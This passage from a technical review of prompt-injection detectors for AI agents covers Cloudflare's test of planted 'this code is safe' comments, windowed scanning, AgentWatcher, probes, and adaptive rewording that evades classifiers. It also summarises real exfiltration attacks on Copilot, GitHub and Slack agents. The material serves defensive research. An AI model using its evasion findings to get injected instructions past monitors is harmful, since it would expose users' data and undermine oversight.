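Another of Biswas's experiments supports this explanation. It added a short command, aimed at a judging model, to about 210 malicious inputs. This raised the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's average score from 0.029 to 0.353, because the commanding tone made the text easier for the classifier to recognise.

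A low threshold could explain why the classifier flagged so many harmless documents, though wording can't. Biswas chose thresholds that flagged 1% of a set of harmless prompts, which were 0.004 for the larger model and 0.021 for the smaller one. At a threshold of 0.004, the classifier would flag even a score of 0.005, the average for an instruction in a document. A classifier can therefore give scores near zero and still have a high false positive rate if its threshold is low enough. With these thresholds, the larger model flagged 14.5% of the harmless host documents and the smaller one flagged 2.7%. *LongPIBench* does not report a threshold for Prompt Guard 2, so its results don't show how high the harmless documents scored.

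The inputs also differed in length. Biswas cut inputs off at 512 tokens, but the longest injected document had only 206, so the classifier always received the whole text. The benchmark's documents are many times longer than 512 tokens, the length above which Meta recommends splitting the input.

On the benchmark, the classifier flagged 41% of the harmless résumés and all of the attacked ones. Cutting the documents off at 512 tokens would not by itself explain this difference if the injections came at the end, because the classifier would then receive the same text for each attacked document as for its harmless original and flag both equally often.

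Splitting would fit the numbers better. If a document is split into 20 pieces, and the classifier wrongly flags each piece independently 3% to 14% of the time, it will flag roughly 45% to 95% of harmless documents. Biswas's false positive rates for short documents, 2.7% and 14.5%, are close to those per-piece rates. However, the benchmark's researchers describe splitting as a separate experiment, which suggests they gave the detectors whole documents in the main one. They may therefore have run Prompt Guard 2 on inputs far longer than it was designed for. Without the threshold and input settings, we can't infer much from the high false positive rate about how the classifier would behave when used as Meta recommends.

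### Cloudflare's test of AI code reviewers

Cloudflare (2026) tested language models on a different task, reviewing code to decide whether it is malicious. The company runs customers' scripts on its network, and in March 2026 its security team found some with thousands of lines of comments telling AI reviewers that the code was safe. The team then inserted between 1 and 1,000 such comments at random places in scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, using 100 scripts in total, and gave the scripts to seven models. The test measured whether the models recognised the scripts as malicious, not whether they noticed the comments.

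Cloudflare concluded that the comments worked best when they made up a tiny part of the file. The models detected 67.3% of the scripts without comments, but only 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file. Detection rose to 77.0% at 1% to 10% and to about 98% or more above 25%, which suggests that adding many comments makes an attack easier to detect.

File size offers a simpler explanation for much of this pattern, as the detection rates for scripts of different sizes show.

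| File size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Large files are more likely to be less than 1% comments, and the models missed most large malicious files even without comments. The average detection rate, weighted by the number of scripts in each group, was 66.8% without comments, 65.1% with one comment and 66.9% with twenty. Small files reach a high ratio of comments most easily, and the models detected nearly all of them even without comments. When every script had 1,000 comments, the seven models detected about 75% on average. This is well below the rates for files with more than 25% comments, which suggests that those files were mostly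 small.

The comments did affect some models. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the original scripts but only 67% after the team added 20 comments. Another cheap model rose from 65% to 75%, and the three most capable models changed by at most five percentage points. The test contained no harmless scripts, so an improvement could also mean that a model had become more likely to label any script malicious.

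Dilution may not be the only reason for the drop for large files, because the malicious code may sometimes have been missing from what the models read. Each model could read at most between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, and Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts. However, Cloudflare reports that some models missed malicious code surrounded by thousands of lines of ordinary library code even when the whole file fitted in their input.

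## Does scanning a document in pieces solve the problem?

Scanning a document in pieces recovers much of the signal that surrounding text hides, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. The developer splits the text into windows, and the detector scores each one separately. The document's score is the highest window score, so harmless windows can't lower it. The detector raises an alarm if that score reaches the threshold.

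Classifiers with a 512-token limit, such as Prompt Guard 2, need to scan long documents in pieces because a single pass would cover about 5% of a 10,000-token report.

### Fitting the window to the injection

In the averaging model, 20 injected tokens that each score one standard deviation above normal give a signal of only 0.2 in a report of 10,020 tokens. If a window of *w* tokens contains the whole injection, the signal in that window is 20/√*w*, which is 4.5 when the window is exactly 20 tokens long. A window shorter than the injection holds at most *w* injected tokens, so its signal is at most √*w*. The signal is therefore strongest when the window and the injection are the same length.

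The threshold also has to rise, because the detector now takes the highest of many scores. The next table allows for this by keeping the false positive rate for the whole report at 5%. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that windows don't overlap, and that the injection starts where a window starts.

| Window length (tokens) | Windows in the report | Signal in an injected window | Reports with injections caught |
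|---|---|---|---|
| 10,020 (whole report) | 1 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 501 | 20 | 0.9 | 7% |
| 60 | 167 | 2.6 | 24% |
| 20 | 501 | 4.5 | 79% |
| 10 | 1,002 | 3.2 | 44% |

Windows of about 500 tokens don't improve detection in this model, because the higher threshold cancels out the stronger signal. A classifier that has learned to react to a single phrase could do better with windows of that size. Very short windows lose accuracy because each holds only part of the injection.

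Injections rarely line up with window boundaries, so developers often let the windows overlap. In DeFuse, Szczepaniak and colleagues started a new 15-word window every 5 words, so a 20-word injection always filled at least one window completely. If the windows didn't overlap, the injection could be split across two of them, with only 10 words in each. With overlapping windows, detection was also about as accurate at the edges of a text as in the middle. For injections placed at five positions from the start to the end of 100-word slices of email, the AUROC was always 0.9998 or 0.9999.

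Even overlapping windows can't recover an instruction whose parts the attacker has placed too far apart for any one window to hold.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a harmless window with probability *a*, and a document has *n* windows whose errors are independent. Each window passes with probability 1 − *a*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The probability that the detector wrongly flags the document is therefore

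1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

DeFuse splits a 20-word text into 2 windows and a 2,000-word text into 398. If *a* is 0.001, the detector wrongly flags 0.2% of the short texts and about 33% of the long ones, even though it is equally accurate on each window.

However, neighbouring windows share 10 of their 15 words, so they are not independent, and a phrase that sets off one will often set off the next. False alarms therefore cluster, and fewer documents contain any than if the windows were independent. Every third window gives a set of 133 that don't overlap. If those are independent, they alone would produce false alarms in about 12% of the 2,000-word texts. If only overlap links the windows, the true rate should lie between 12% and 33%. Windows from the same document also share a topic and an author, which could lower the rate further.

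The document-length experiment by Szczepaniak and colleagues comes close to this arithmetic. Catching every attack meant accepting a false positive rate of 0.2% at 20 words and 29.6% at 2,000. An *a* of about 0.001 would produce both rates, so the number of windows alone could explain the rise. The formula fits the lengths in between less well. At 500 words, for example, it predicts about 9%, but the measured rate, which is erratic, dipped to 5.6%.

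A steadier measurement from the same experiment is the share of harmless slices that DeFuse flagged at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The last column below gives the formula's prediction for *a* = 0.02, a value chosen here to fit the results.

| Words | Windows in a harmless slice | Flagged by DeFuse | Formula with *a* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 8 | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
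| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100.0% | over 99.9% |

The fit is close, but it doesn't show that the windows are independent. Clustered false alarms would give a similar curve with a smaller apparent *a*, because the number of clusters also grows with the length of the text. False alarms do seem to cluster here. The 20-word slices have two windows each and a false alarm rate of 6.4%, so the windows must average at least 3.2% each, well above the 2% that fits the longer slices.

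At 2,000 words, DeFuse flagged every harmless slice at a threshold of 0.5 but still had an AUROC of 0.9978. The AUROC compares the scores of attacks with those of harmless slices of the same length. Nearly all the harmless slices scored lower than the attacks, so a higher threshold could separate the two.

### Thresholds that depend on length

A length-aware threshold is one that rises with the number of windows. To keep the false positive rate for a whole document at α, a developer can solve the formula for the rate allowed in each window:

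*a* = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*n*).

For a 5% rate per document, this allows false alarms in 0.28% of the windows in a 100-word text, but only 0.013% of those in a 2,000-word text, or about one window in 7,800. The developer needs many thousands of harmless windows to find the threshold for such a low rate. The formula also assumes that overlapping windows are independent, so it will usually set the threshold a little higher than necessary. A developer can avoid this assumption by grouping harmless documents by length and finding, for each group, the threshold that flags 5% of its documents.

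Szczepaniak and colleagues chose a single threshold that should flag 5% of harmless Enron emails, then used it on full-length documents from other collections.

| Collection | Median words | Median windows | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 200 | 38 | 5.8% |
| Clinton emails | 200 | 38 | 9.3% |
| C4 web pages | 212 | 40 | 17.7% |
| Wikipedia articles | 979 | 193 | 46.0% |
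| Government reports | 6,690 | 1,335 | 83.9% |

DeFuse caught at least 99.9% of the attacks in every collection, but it also blocked five out of six government reports, so an agent that reads such reports could hardly use it. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the number of windows, not the kind of text. This probably explains most of the increase, but the median web page was barely longer than the median Enron email, and the web pages produced three times as many false alarms. A minority of very long pages could account for this, or the classifier may be more likely to flag web text than office email of similar length.

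A second test suggests that the kind of text matters somewhat. The researchers cut every document to 100 words and chose a new threshold on Enron emails. DeFuse then flagged 3.6% of the Enron emails and 8.5% of the Wikipedia articles. Adjusting the threshold only for length would not correct for this difference.

Raising the threshold to reduce false positives also requires scores that are sufficiently spread out. Szczepaniak and colleagues ran a version of DeFuse on an agent's tool outputs and aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. But 4.5% of the harmless outputs scored 0.9999 or more, and the scores were so tightly bunched near the maximum that no threshold gave a rate close to 1%. The researchers therefore used a stricter threshold that flagged 0.10% of harmless outputs. Attacks with delayed triggers then succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% without a defence. With a looser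 threshold that flagged 5% of harmless outputs, they succeeded only 3.0% of the time.

### Choosing a segment size

Short windows suit DeFuse partly because it is simple enough to score them quickly. It turns each window into a list of numbers and applies a linear classifier, so a laptop can scan a 2,000-word text with 398 windows in about 10 milliseconds. On similar hardware, Prompt Guard 2 took about 31 milliseconds per pass on texts with a median length of 37 words. At that speed, scoring 398 windows one after another would take about 12 seconds, though a developer could shorten this by processing many at once. Larger classifiers are therefore likely to scan larger pieces, which leave more harmless text around an injection.

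*LongPIBench* tested different segment sizes on its long documents. It split each input into segments of equal length, ran the detector on each one, and counted the whole input as an attack if the detector flagged any segment. With smaller segments, most detectors missed fewer attacks but raised substantially more false alarms. No detector balanced these two errors well at any segment size, and the paper concludes that splitting long inputs is not enough to make existing detectors robust.

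Both trends follow from the arithmetic above. Larger segments dilute the injection, while smaller ones give the detector more chances to be wrong. The result is still discouraging because the benchmark's default attack, a long and insistent message from a supposed authority, should be easier to find than a short, polite request.

But the test may understate how well scanning in segments can work. If the researchers used the same threshold for every segment size, smaller segments would have caused more false alarms per document simply because there were more of them, even with a detector that usually scored attacks above harmless segments. With its threshold unchanged, DeFuse flagged every 2,000-word slice, and raising the threshold solved most of the problem. It would be fairer to set a threshold for each segment size that keeps the false positive rate per document constant, and then compare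 how many attacks are missed.

### Inspecting only the passages that influenced an action

A detector could avoid scoring hundreds of windows by first narrowing down which passages to inspect. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) waits until the agent has chosen its next action, then uses attention weights to find the passages that led to it and inspects only those.

An open model, by default Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the user's task, everything the agent has retrieved so far, and the chosen action. For each retrieved token *i*, the program averages the attention that the action's tokens give it, over all of the model's layers and attention heads. If this average is *A*(*i*), each stretch of 10 tokens gets the score

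*S*(*i*) = [*A*(*i*) + *A*(*i* + 1) + … + *A*(*i* + 9)] / 10.

The program keeps the stretch with the highest score, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It then does the same for the next-highest stretches, skipping any passage that overlaps with one it has already kept, until it has three passages. Together they contain at most 630 tokens, however long the original text was. If the agent has retrieved fewer than 630 tokens, the program keeps them all.

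The extra tokens matter because language models tend to collect information about a passage at a few tokens, such as full stops, which later tokens then attend to heavily. The peak may therefore fall on a punctuation mark near the injection rather than on the words that best reveal it. A token can only collect information from the tokens before it, which may be why the default settings keep more text before the peak than after it.

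A second, smaller model then checks the three passages for injections. It also receives a summary of the user's task, the agent's action and a list of rules. One rule counts requests for work beyond the user's task as injections, while another exempts instructions that the agent needs to complete that task. The model writes a brief explanation and a verdict, and quotes any injection it finds. Wang and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples, half of which contained injections.

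This design makes one judgement per check instead of one per window, so longer documents no longer add chances for a false alarm, but checking more actions still does. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, 30 checks would interrupt 26% of harmless runs. The checks in a real run would probably not be independent, because the same email can be among the selected passages in several checks.

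### How well AgentWatcher works

Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and banking software, and on six collections of long texts. The long-text attacks used either a direct instruction or a combined version that adds phrases meant to pull the model away from its original task. They also ran the judging model without the step that selects passages, to measure how much that step contributes. The long-text figures below are averages over the six collections.

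| Attack success rate | No defence | Judging model without selection | Full AgentWatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, standard attack | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| AgentDojo, attack that also names the tools to use | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Long texts, direct attack | 39% | 6% | 3% |
| Long texts, combined attack | 58% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the protection came from the judging model and its rules. Selecting passages halved the success rate of direct attacks on long texts, which was already low, and made no difference to the other attacks. It also reduces the amount of text the judging model has to read. The results are therefore stronger evidence for giving a detector the user's task and the agent's action than for narrowing down the text.

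How the program divides the text affected the results in some cases. When the researchers replaced AgentWatcher's sliding windows with average attention over fixed segments, direct attacks on government reports succeeded 18% of the time, up from 6%. They argue that fixed segments can split an injection at a boundary. However, another method with fixed segments also had a 6% attack success rate on the same test, so splitting the text this way does not always let more attacks through.

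AgentWatcher had little effect on the agents' ordinary work. Without attacks, the AgentDojo agent completed 73% of its tasks with no defence and 71% with AgentWatcher, and scores on the long texts hardly changed. This suggests false alarms were rare, but the researchers don't report a false positive rate. With AgentWatcher, AgentDojo attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time across seven agent models, none newer than 2025.

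False alarms were a bigger problem on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks in which harmless messages often contain instructions. No attack succeeded there, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its tasks. In one case, the user had asked the agent to buy a set of pencils. The agent had also retrieved an email from a friend who wanted a light bulb and had sent her account name and password to pay for it. The judging model flagged this as an injection, although the email was harmless and the agent was only verifying a one-time password for the purchase. The model is instructed to report any injection in the selected passages, even one that has not affected the action. Attention determines which passages the model reads but doesn't indicate whether a request in them is legitimate.

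AgentWatcher is also slow, taking an average of 8.2 seconds per check on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, mostly because the judging model writes out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues recommend checking only risky actions, such as running shell commands or accessing credentials, and letting an agent read files or run tests unchecked. For very long runs, they suggest searching only the most recently retrieved texts. That would save time, but the search could miss an instruction with a delayed trigger in an older text.

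The researchers also tried adaptive attacks on a set of code-completion tasks. Four of the attacks surrounded the injection with text meant to mislead the judging model, for example by claiming that someone had already checked the content. These succeeded 3% to 9% of the time, compared with 21% to 28% without a defence. Two automated methods repeatedly revised the injection in response to the agent's and the judging model's replies. They succeeded 6% and 8% of the time, compared with 55% and 60% without a defence. None of these attacks was designed specifically to draw attention away from the injected passage, so the tests provide little evidence of how easily an attacker could make AgentWatcher inspect the wrong text.

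## How far can published detection rates be trusted?

A published detection rate describes one detector, at one threshold, on one set of attacks and one set of harmless texts. When researchers change the texts, the rate often drops sharply. Protect AI reports that its classifier catches 99.74% of attacks, but the same classifier caught only about 24% in tests by Zou and colleagues. Even an accurate rate can be misleading, because attacks are usually far rarer in ordinary use than in a test set.

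### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the inputs an agent reads is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

In general, if a fraction π of inputs are attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

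π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

When attacks are rare, this share depends mostly on the false positive rate. If the detector in the example caught every attack, the share would still be only 9%. If it instead flagged 0.1% of harmless inputs, the share would rise to 49%.

Nobody knows exactly how common attacks are, and the rate varies with the source. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) assume that 1% of the tool outputs an agent reads contain an attack. They note that this is higher than estimates for web pages and close to an estimate for résumés. At that rate, about half of the alarms from the detector above would be correct.

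How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the developer handles flagged outputs. If the agent refuses to read anything flagged, a 1% false positive rate means losing about 10,000 harmless tool outputs in every million. Some developers instead use a fast detector as a first filter and send whatever it flags to a slower judging model. At about one second per check, rechecking those 10,000 outputs would take less than three hours of computing.

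A detector's overall accuracy also looks high when attacks are rare. In the example, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% of the inputs correctly.

### Using one threshold on different kinds of text

A developer has to choose a detector's threshold before knowing everything an agent will read. Biswas tested how well such a choice holds up. For each detector, Biswas set the threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts from a public dataset, then applied it unchanged to attacks from the same dataset, to jailbreaks, and to instructions added at the end of emails and tables. Some of those instructions inserted scams or misinformation, and others changed the form of the model's answer, such as its language.

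The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed. The judging model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Biswas prompted it to classify whether each input contained an injection.

| Attacks | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, same dataset | 55% | 53% | 84% | 31% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
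| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% | 47% |
| Changes to the answer's form, in documents | 69% | 69% | 97% | 80.5% |

The three classifiers missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the classifier and the test. Applying the threshold to new text explains only part of the high miss rates, because the classifiers already missed 53% to 84% of attacks on the dataset used to set it. They did best on jailbreaks, which resemble the attacks their developers had in mind. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on 399 harmless prompts depends on the four or so that score highest, so a few odd prompts can shift it.

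Biswas also reset the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents. The classifiers then missed 68% to 100% of the attacks in documents. The harmless documents often scored as high as the attacks, so no threshold could separate them well. Protect AI's classifier had an AUROC of 0.42 on the instructions that changed the answer's form, meaning a harmless document scored higher than an attack more often than not.

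Every input with an injection was shorter than the 512-token cut-off, so truncation does not explain these misses. The median length of these inputs was only 19 tokens, about the same as for the direct prompts, so most of the "documents" were at most a sentence or two long. The test therefore provides little evidence about long documents, where the cut-off would remove an instruction added at the end.

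### Good ranking with a bad threshold

The judging model missed 80.5% of the attacks whose instructions changed the answer's form, even though it scored such an attack above a harmless document about 91% of the time (an AUROC of 0.909).

Both can be true because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the miss rate depends on where they fall relative to the threshold. Suppose every harmless document scores 0.001 and every attack scores 0.01. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.1 misses every attack. The judging model's scores on documents were also low overall. Its threshold flagged 1% of the harmless prompts but only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so it was much harder to exceed on documents than Biswas had intended.

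Biswas's conclusion that only the threshold was wrong may be too generous to the judging model, because Biswas does not report how many attacks the model would have caught with a threshold set on harmless documents. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate, as the first Prompt Guard's results showed.

A detector with a high AUROC can miss many attacks even when its threshold was set on the right kind of text. *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that sort news articles by topic. Injected text can change the topic a model chooses, but it often lowers the model's confidence in that choice, so the study used low confidence as a sign of an attack. This signal had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.90 on four of the five systems tested.

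They then set a threshold that flagged at most 5% of clean articles. On three systems accessed through a provider's service, the monitor missed 51% to 70% of the successful attacks that used a plain injected note. The models were almost 100% confident about most clean articles, but only 62% to 70% confident about the few that determined the threshold. An attack that left a model 80% confident stood out from a typical clean article but still passed because it was above the threshold. The experiment tested models that sorted articles, not agents with tools, but the same problem can affect any detector that gives a few harmless inputs extreme scores.

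### Attacks that score as almost certainly safe

Biswas found that the attacks detectors missed tended to score far below the threshold, so having a person review borderline cases would catch few of them. The average score among missed attacks implied at least 99% confidence that the text was safe, for every detector and every test with enough misses to measure.

Part of this result follows from the low thresholds. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so any attack it missed had to score below that. Biswas acknowledges this but reports that the missed attacks scored below the threshold by an average factor of two to thirty.

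The average score of all attacks, caught or missed, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave jailbreaks an average score of 0.94 but gave the instructions that changed the answer's form an average of about 0.003. Sending uncertain cases to a person would not help with those instructions, because their scores were too low to count as uncertain.

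Standard checks of a detector's confidence can miss this problem. One such check, calibration error, is the average gap between a detector's scores and the actual fraction of attacks among inputs with similar scores. For scams and misinformation in documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so large errors on them had little effect on the average. Attacks are rarer in real use, so the overall error would be even lower there.

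### Over-defence

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it contains words common in attacks, such as "ignore" or "system". For example, a detector could flag an email that tells staff to ignore last week's schedule, or a security newsletter that explains prompt injection.

NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts, deliberately includes such words to test for this. At Biswas's frozen thresholds, Protect AI's classifier flagged 46% of them, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19%, the smaller one flagged 13%, and the judging model flagged 3%. The same thresholds flagged only 1% of the original harmless prompts, so a false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless examples are used to measure it. Few emails are written to look suspicious, so the NotInject rates don't predict how often these detectors would flag ordinary email.

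Raising a detector's threshold to reduce over-defence can make it miss most attacks. When Biswas set the thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in NotInject, Protect AI's classifier missed 95% of the direct injections. That classifier and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model both missed every attack embedded in a document.

Akinrele and Gowda tried to reduce over-defence with handwritten rules. The rules raise a text's score when it contains an attempt to override instructions or imitates a system message. They lower the score when the text discusses these techniques for research, teaching or defence, unless they detect stronger signs of an attack. Combining this score with a trained classifier improved results slightly in some tests but not in others.

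### What injection probes learn

Similarly, probes may learn to recognise the circumstances of an attack instead of the attack itself. Researchers usually test them on runs that contain an attack. The positive examples are points just after the agent has read injected text, and the negative examples are all other points in the same runs. The two groups therefore also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read.

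To see how much this matters, Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on only seven numbers, without access to the text or the model's activations. Four numbers described the position in the conversation, such as the number of tool outputs so far, and three gave the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. They used six open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use email, banking and similar tools.

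This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on applications it had seen in training and 0.91 to 0.96 on new ones. Actual probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86, and length added the rest, because an injection makes a tool output longer. A detector could therefore do well without recognising an injection, as in the test that compared bare injected sentences with whole documents.

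Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with three harmless versions of the same point in the same task. A "clean twin" is that point in a run without the injection. A "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting, including its opening and signature, but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice, such as one saying a meeting has moved. The third version replaces the injection with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

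The AUROC of the seven-number classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against the clean twins. The standard probes did better, with a median of 0.87 in familiar applications, so they had learned something about the injections. But at the default threshold of 0.5, these probes flagged most of the clean twins and nearly all of the look-alikes.

To fix this, the researchers added matched negatives to the training data. These are harmless examples that resemble an attack in everything except the attacker's request, so a probe cannot separate the two by position or formatting. The researchers added the clean twins, the look-alikes and the rest of the clean runs. They also added attacks without special formatting, so that a probe could not rely on formatting to identify an attack.

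Their probe also used a slightly different linear classifier. The middle column below separates the effect of that change from that of the new data. The figures are medians over the six models, in applications seen during training, at the default threshold.

| Share flagged | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without formatting | 98% | 97% | 96% |
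| Clean twins | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 81% | 33% |

Most of the drop in false alarms came from the training data, and detection hardly changed. If 1% of tool outputs contained attacks, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million outputs to a second check, and the new one would send 74,000. At one second per check, this would take 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 with the new one.

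The benefit was smaller with a stricter threshold, chosen to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. The share of look-alikes flagged still fell from 22% to 2%, but the share of harmless instructions flagged fell only from 14% to 12%. Detection of the attacks that had fooled the agent rose from 79% to 95%, though the new classifier had already reached 91% on the old data.

In applications that were not in the training data, matched negatives again reduced false alarms on clean twins from 70% to 6%. But at the default threshold, the probe trained with them flagged only 58% of the attacks without formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. With a threshold set on harmless traffic from the new application, the new probe still caught fewer successful attacks than the standard one (74% compared with 87%).

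Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple filter that counts words and pairs of words in the latest tool output. In new applications, it separated attacks from their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99. But with a threshold carried over from the training applications, it caught only 38% of successful attacks, the same problem that Biswas found with the judging model. Setting the threshold from the new application's own traffic raised this to 87%.

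All these results come from one benchmark with six attack templates. The benchmark also reuses attacker accounts within each application, so a detector may learn to recognise an account number or email address that a real attacker would change.

### PIShield in its own tests and in later ones

PIShield shows how much results can depend on who chooses the texts. Zou and colleagues reported that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts and missed 1.4% of attacks on average. Both rates were lower than those of any of the eight detectors they compared it with. In later tests, it flagged nearly half of Szczepaniak and colleagues' harmless documents and missed up to 85% of the attacks in *LongPIBench*, depending on the task.

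The probe's training data included Wikipedia texts of up to 10,000 words, and Zou and colleagues tested it on two collections of long texts, where it missed at most 2% of attacks. But they inserted the same instruction three times in each test document, which gave the probe more to detect. The attacks in long documents also all followed one pattern, asking for a wrong answer to a particular question.

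The harmless texts probably affected the results too. Many of the original ones were reference passages or reading-test material, which seldom contain instructions. Szczepaniak and colleagues' documents included company email and chat data, where instructions are common. A probe that has learned to recognise instructions will flag many of these harmless messages.

The original figures still apply to attacks and documents like those in the original tests, but a developer whose agent reads other material has to measure the error rates again.

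### Detecting an injection and detecting its success

Detection rates may also differ because detectors respond to different stages of an attack. A model can detect an instruction in a text without following it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who both work at the security vendor Operant AI, tested whether signals inside a model track the presence of an injection or its success.

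They adapted five methods to two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The PIShield probe checks for injected instructions. J-Lens translates a model's activations into words the model might be about to use, and Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on words related to attacks. Attention Tracker measures whether attention has moved away from the user's instruction. The role probe measures whether the model represents outside text as if it came from a trusted source. The exposure probe predicts whether an agent has just read an injection, and Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe follows the same design.

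Each model received 2,000 attacks in documents. A judging model classified each response by whether it followed the attacker's instruction, and found 800 that did for Qwen and 569 for Gemma. Gupta and Tembey then calculated separate AUROCs for the successful and failed attacks, comparing each group with the same 1,000 harmless inputs.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
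|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three detectors were better at detecting attacks that worked. The choice of attacks can therefore change which detector scores higher. Over all the attacks on Gemma, PIShield had an AUROC of 0.935 and Attention Tracker had 0.707. Over only the attacks that worked, PIShield had 0.821 and Attention Tracker had 0.887.

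Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a model to recognise and reject, so a probe for injected instructions works best on attacks that would have failed anyway. Attention Tracker measures something closer to the attack's influence, because a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The successful and failed attacks were different texts, so their wording, length or subject could also explain the gap. The researchers had also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked. These replacements made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, and all used the same general method, which might be unusually easy or hard to detect. But they made up only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen, where the pattern was the same. The researchers also modified the five methods,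 so the figures do not measure the original versions.

Other studies have found different relationships between detection and success. In the email contest, the attacks that the defences caught had triggered the tool more often than the ones they missed. Biswas tested instructions placed in documents on two small Qwen models and found that caught and missed attacks succeeded at similar rates. For Protect AI's classifier and the larger Prompt Guard 2, 38% to 44% of missed attacks succeeded, compared with 37% to 46% of caught ones. The classifiers missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked. A developer therefore cannot assume that the attacks a detector misses are the weak ones, and needs to measure detection on successful attacks separately.

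### Adaptive attacks

Most of the tests described so far used attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Real attackers can change a failed attack and try again, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that published defences generally do much worse against attacks adapted to them.

An attack may need little adaptation to evade a monitor. When Yao and colleagues added one sentence meant to make the model more confident, their confidence monitor missed 99% to 100% of the successful attacks on the three systems they accessed through a provider. The AUROC was still between 0.70 and 0.79, so reporting only the AUROC would have hidden an almost complete failure.

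Rewording an injection to evade a detector can also weaken the attack. Biswas had a language model reword 91 injections, with access only to the detectors' scores, and kept the version that each detector scored as least suspicious. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model then missed 99% of them, up from 59%, and Protect AI's classifier missed 87%, up from 65%. But the reworded attacks succeeded only 15% to 20% of the time on the smaller Qwen model, down from 38.5%.

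Biswas emphasises that about one injection in six both escaped detection and still worked after rewording. But 23% to 29% of the original attacks in the full set of 210 already did both on the same model. On average, rewording left the attacker worse off, even though it made the miss rates much higher. An attacker could do better by testing the versions and keeping whichever worked, and a stronger search might find wording that was both inconspicuous and effective.

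### Attacks on commercial agents

Attacks on commercial products have worked outside benchmarks. Kale and Vishwanath cite three demonstrations from 2024 and 2025. An email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking on anything. A message in a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish data from its user's private repositories. A message in a public Slack channel made Slack's AI assistant leak content from private channels. These cases show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

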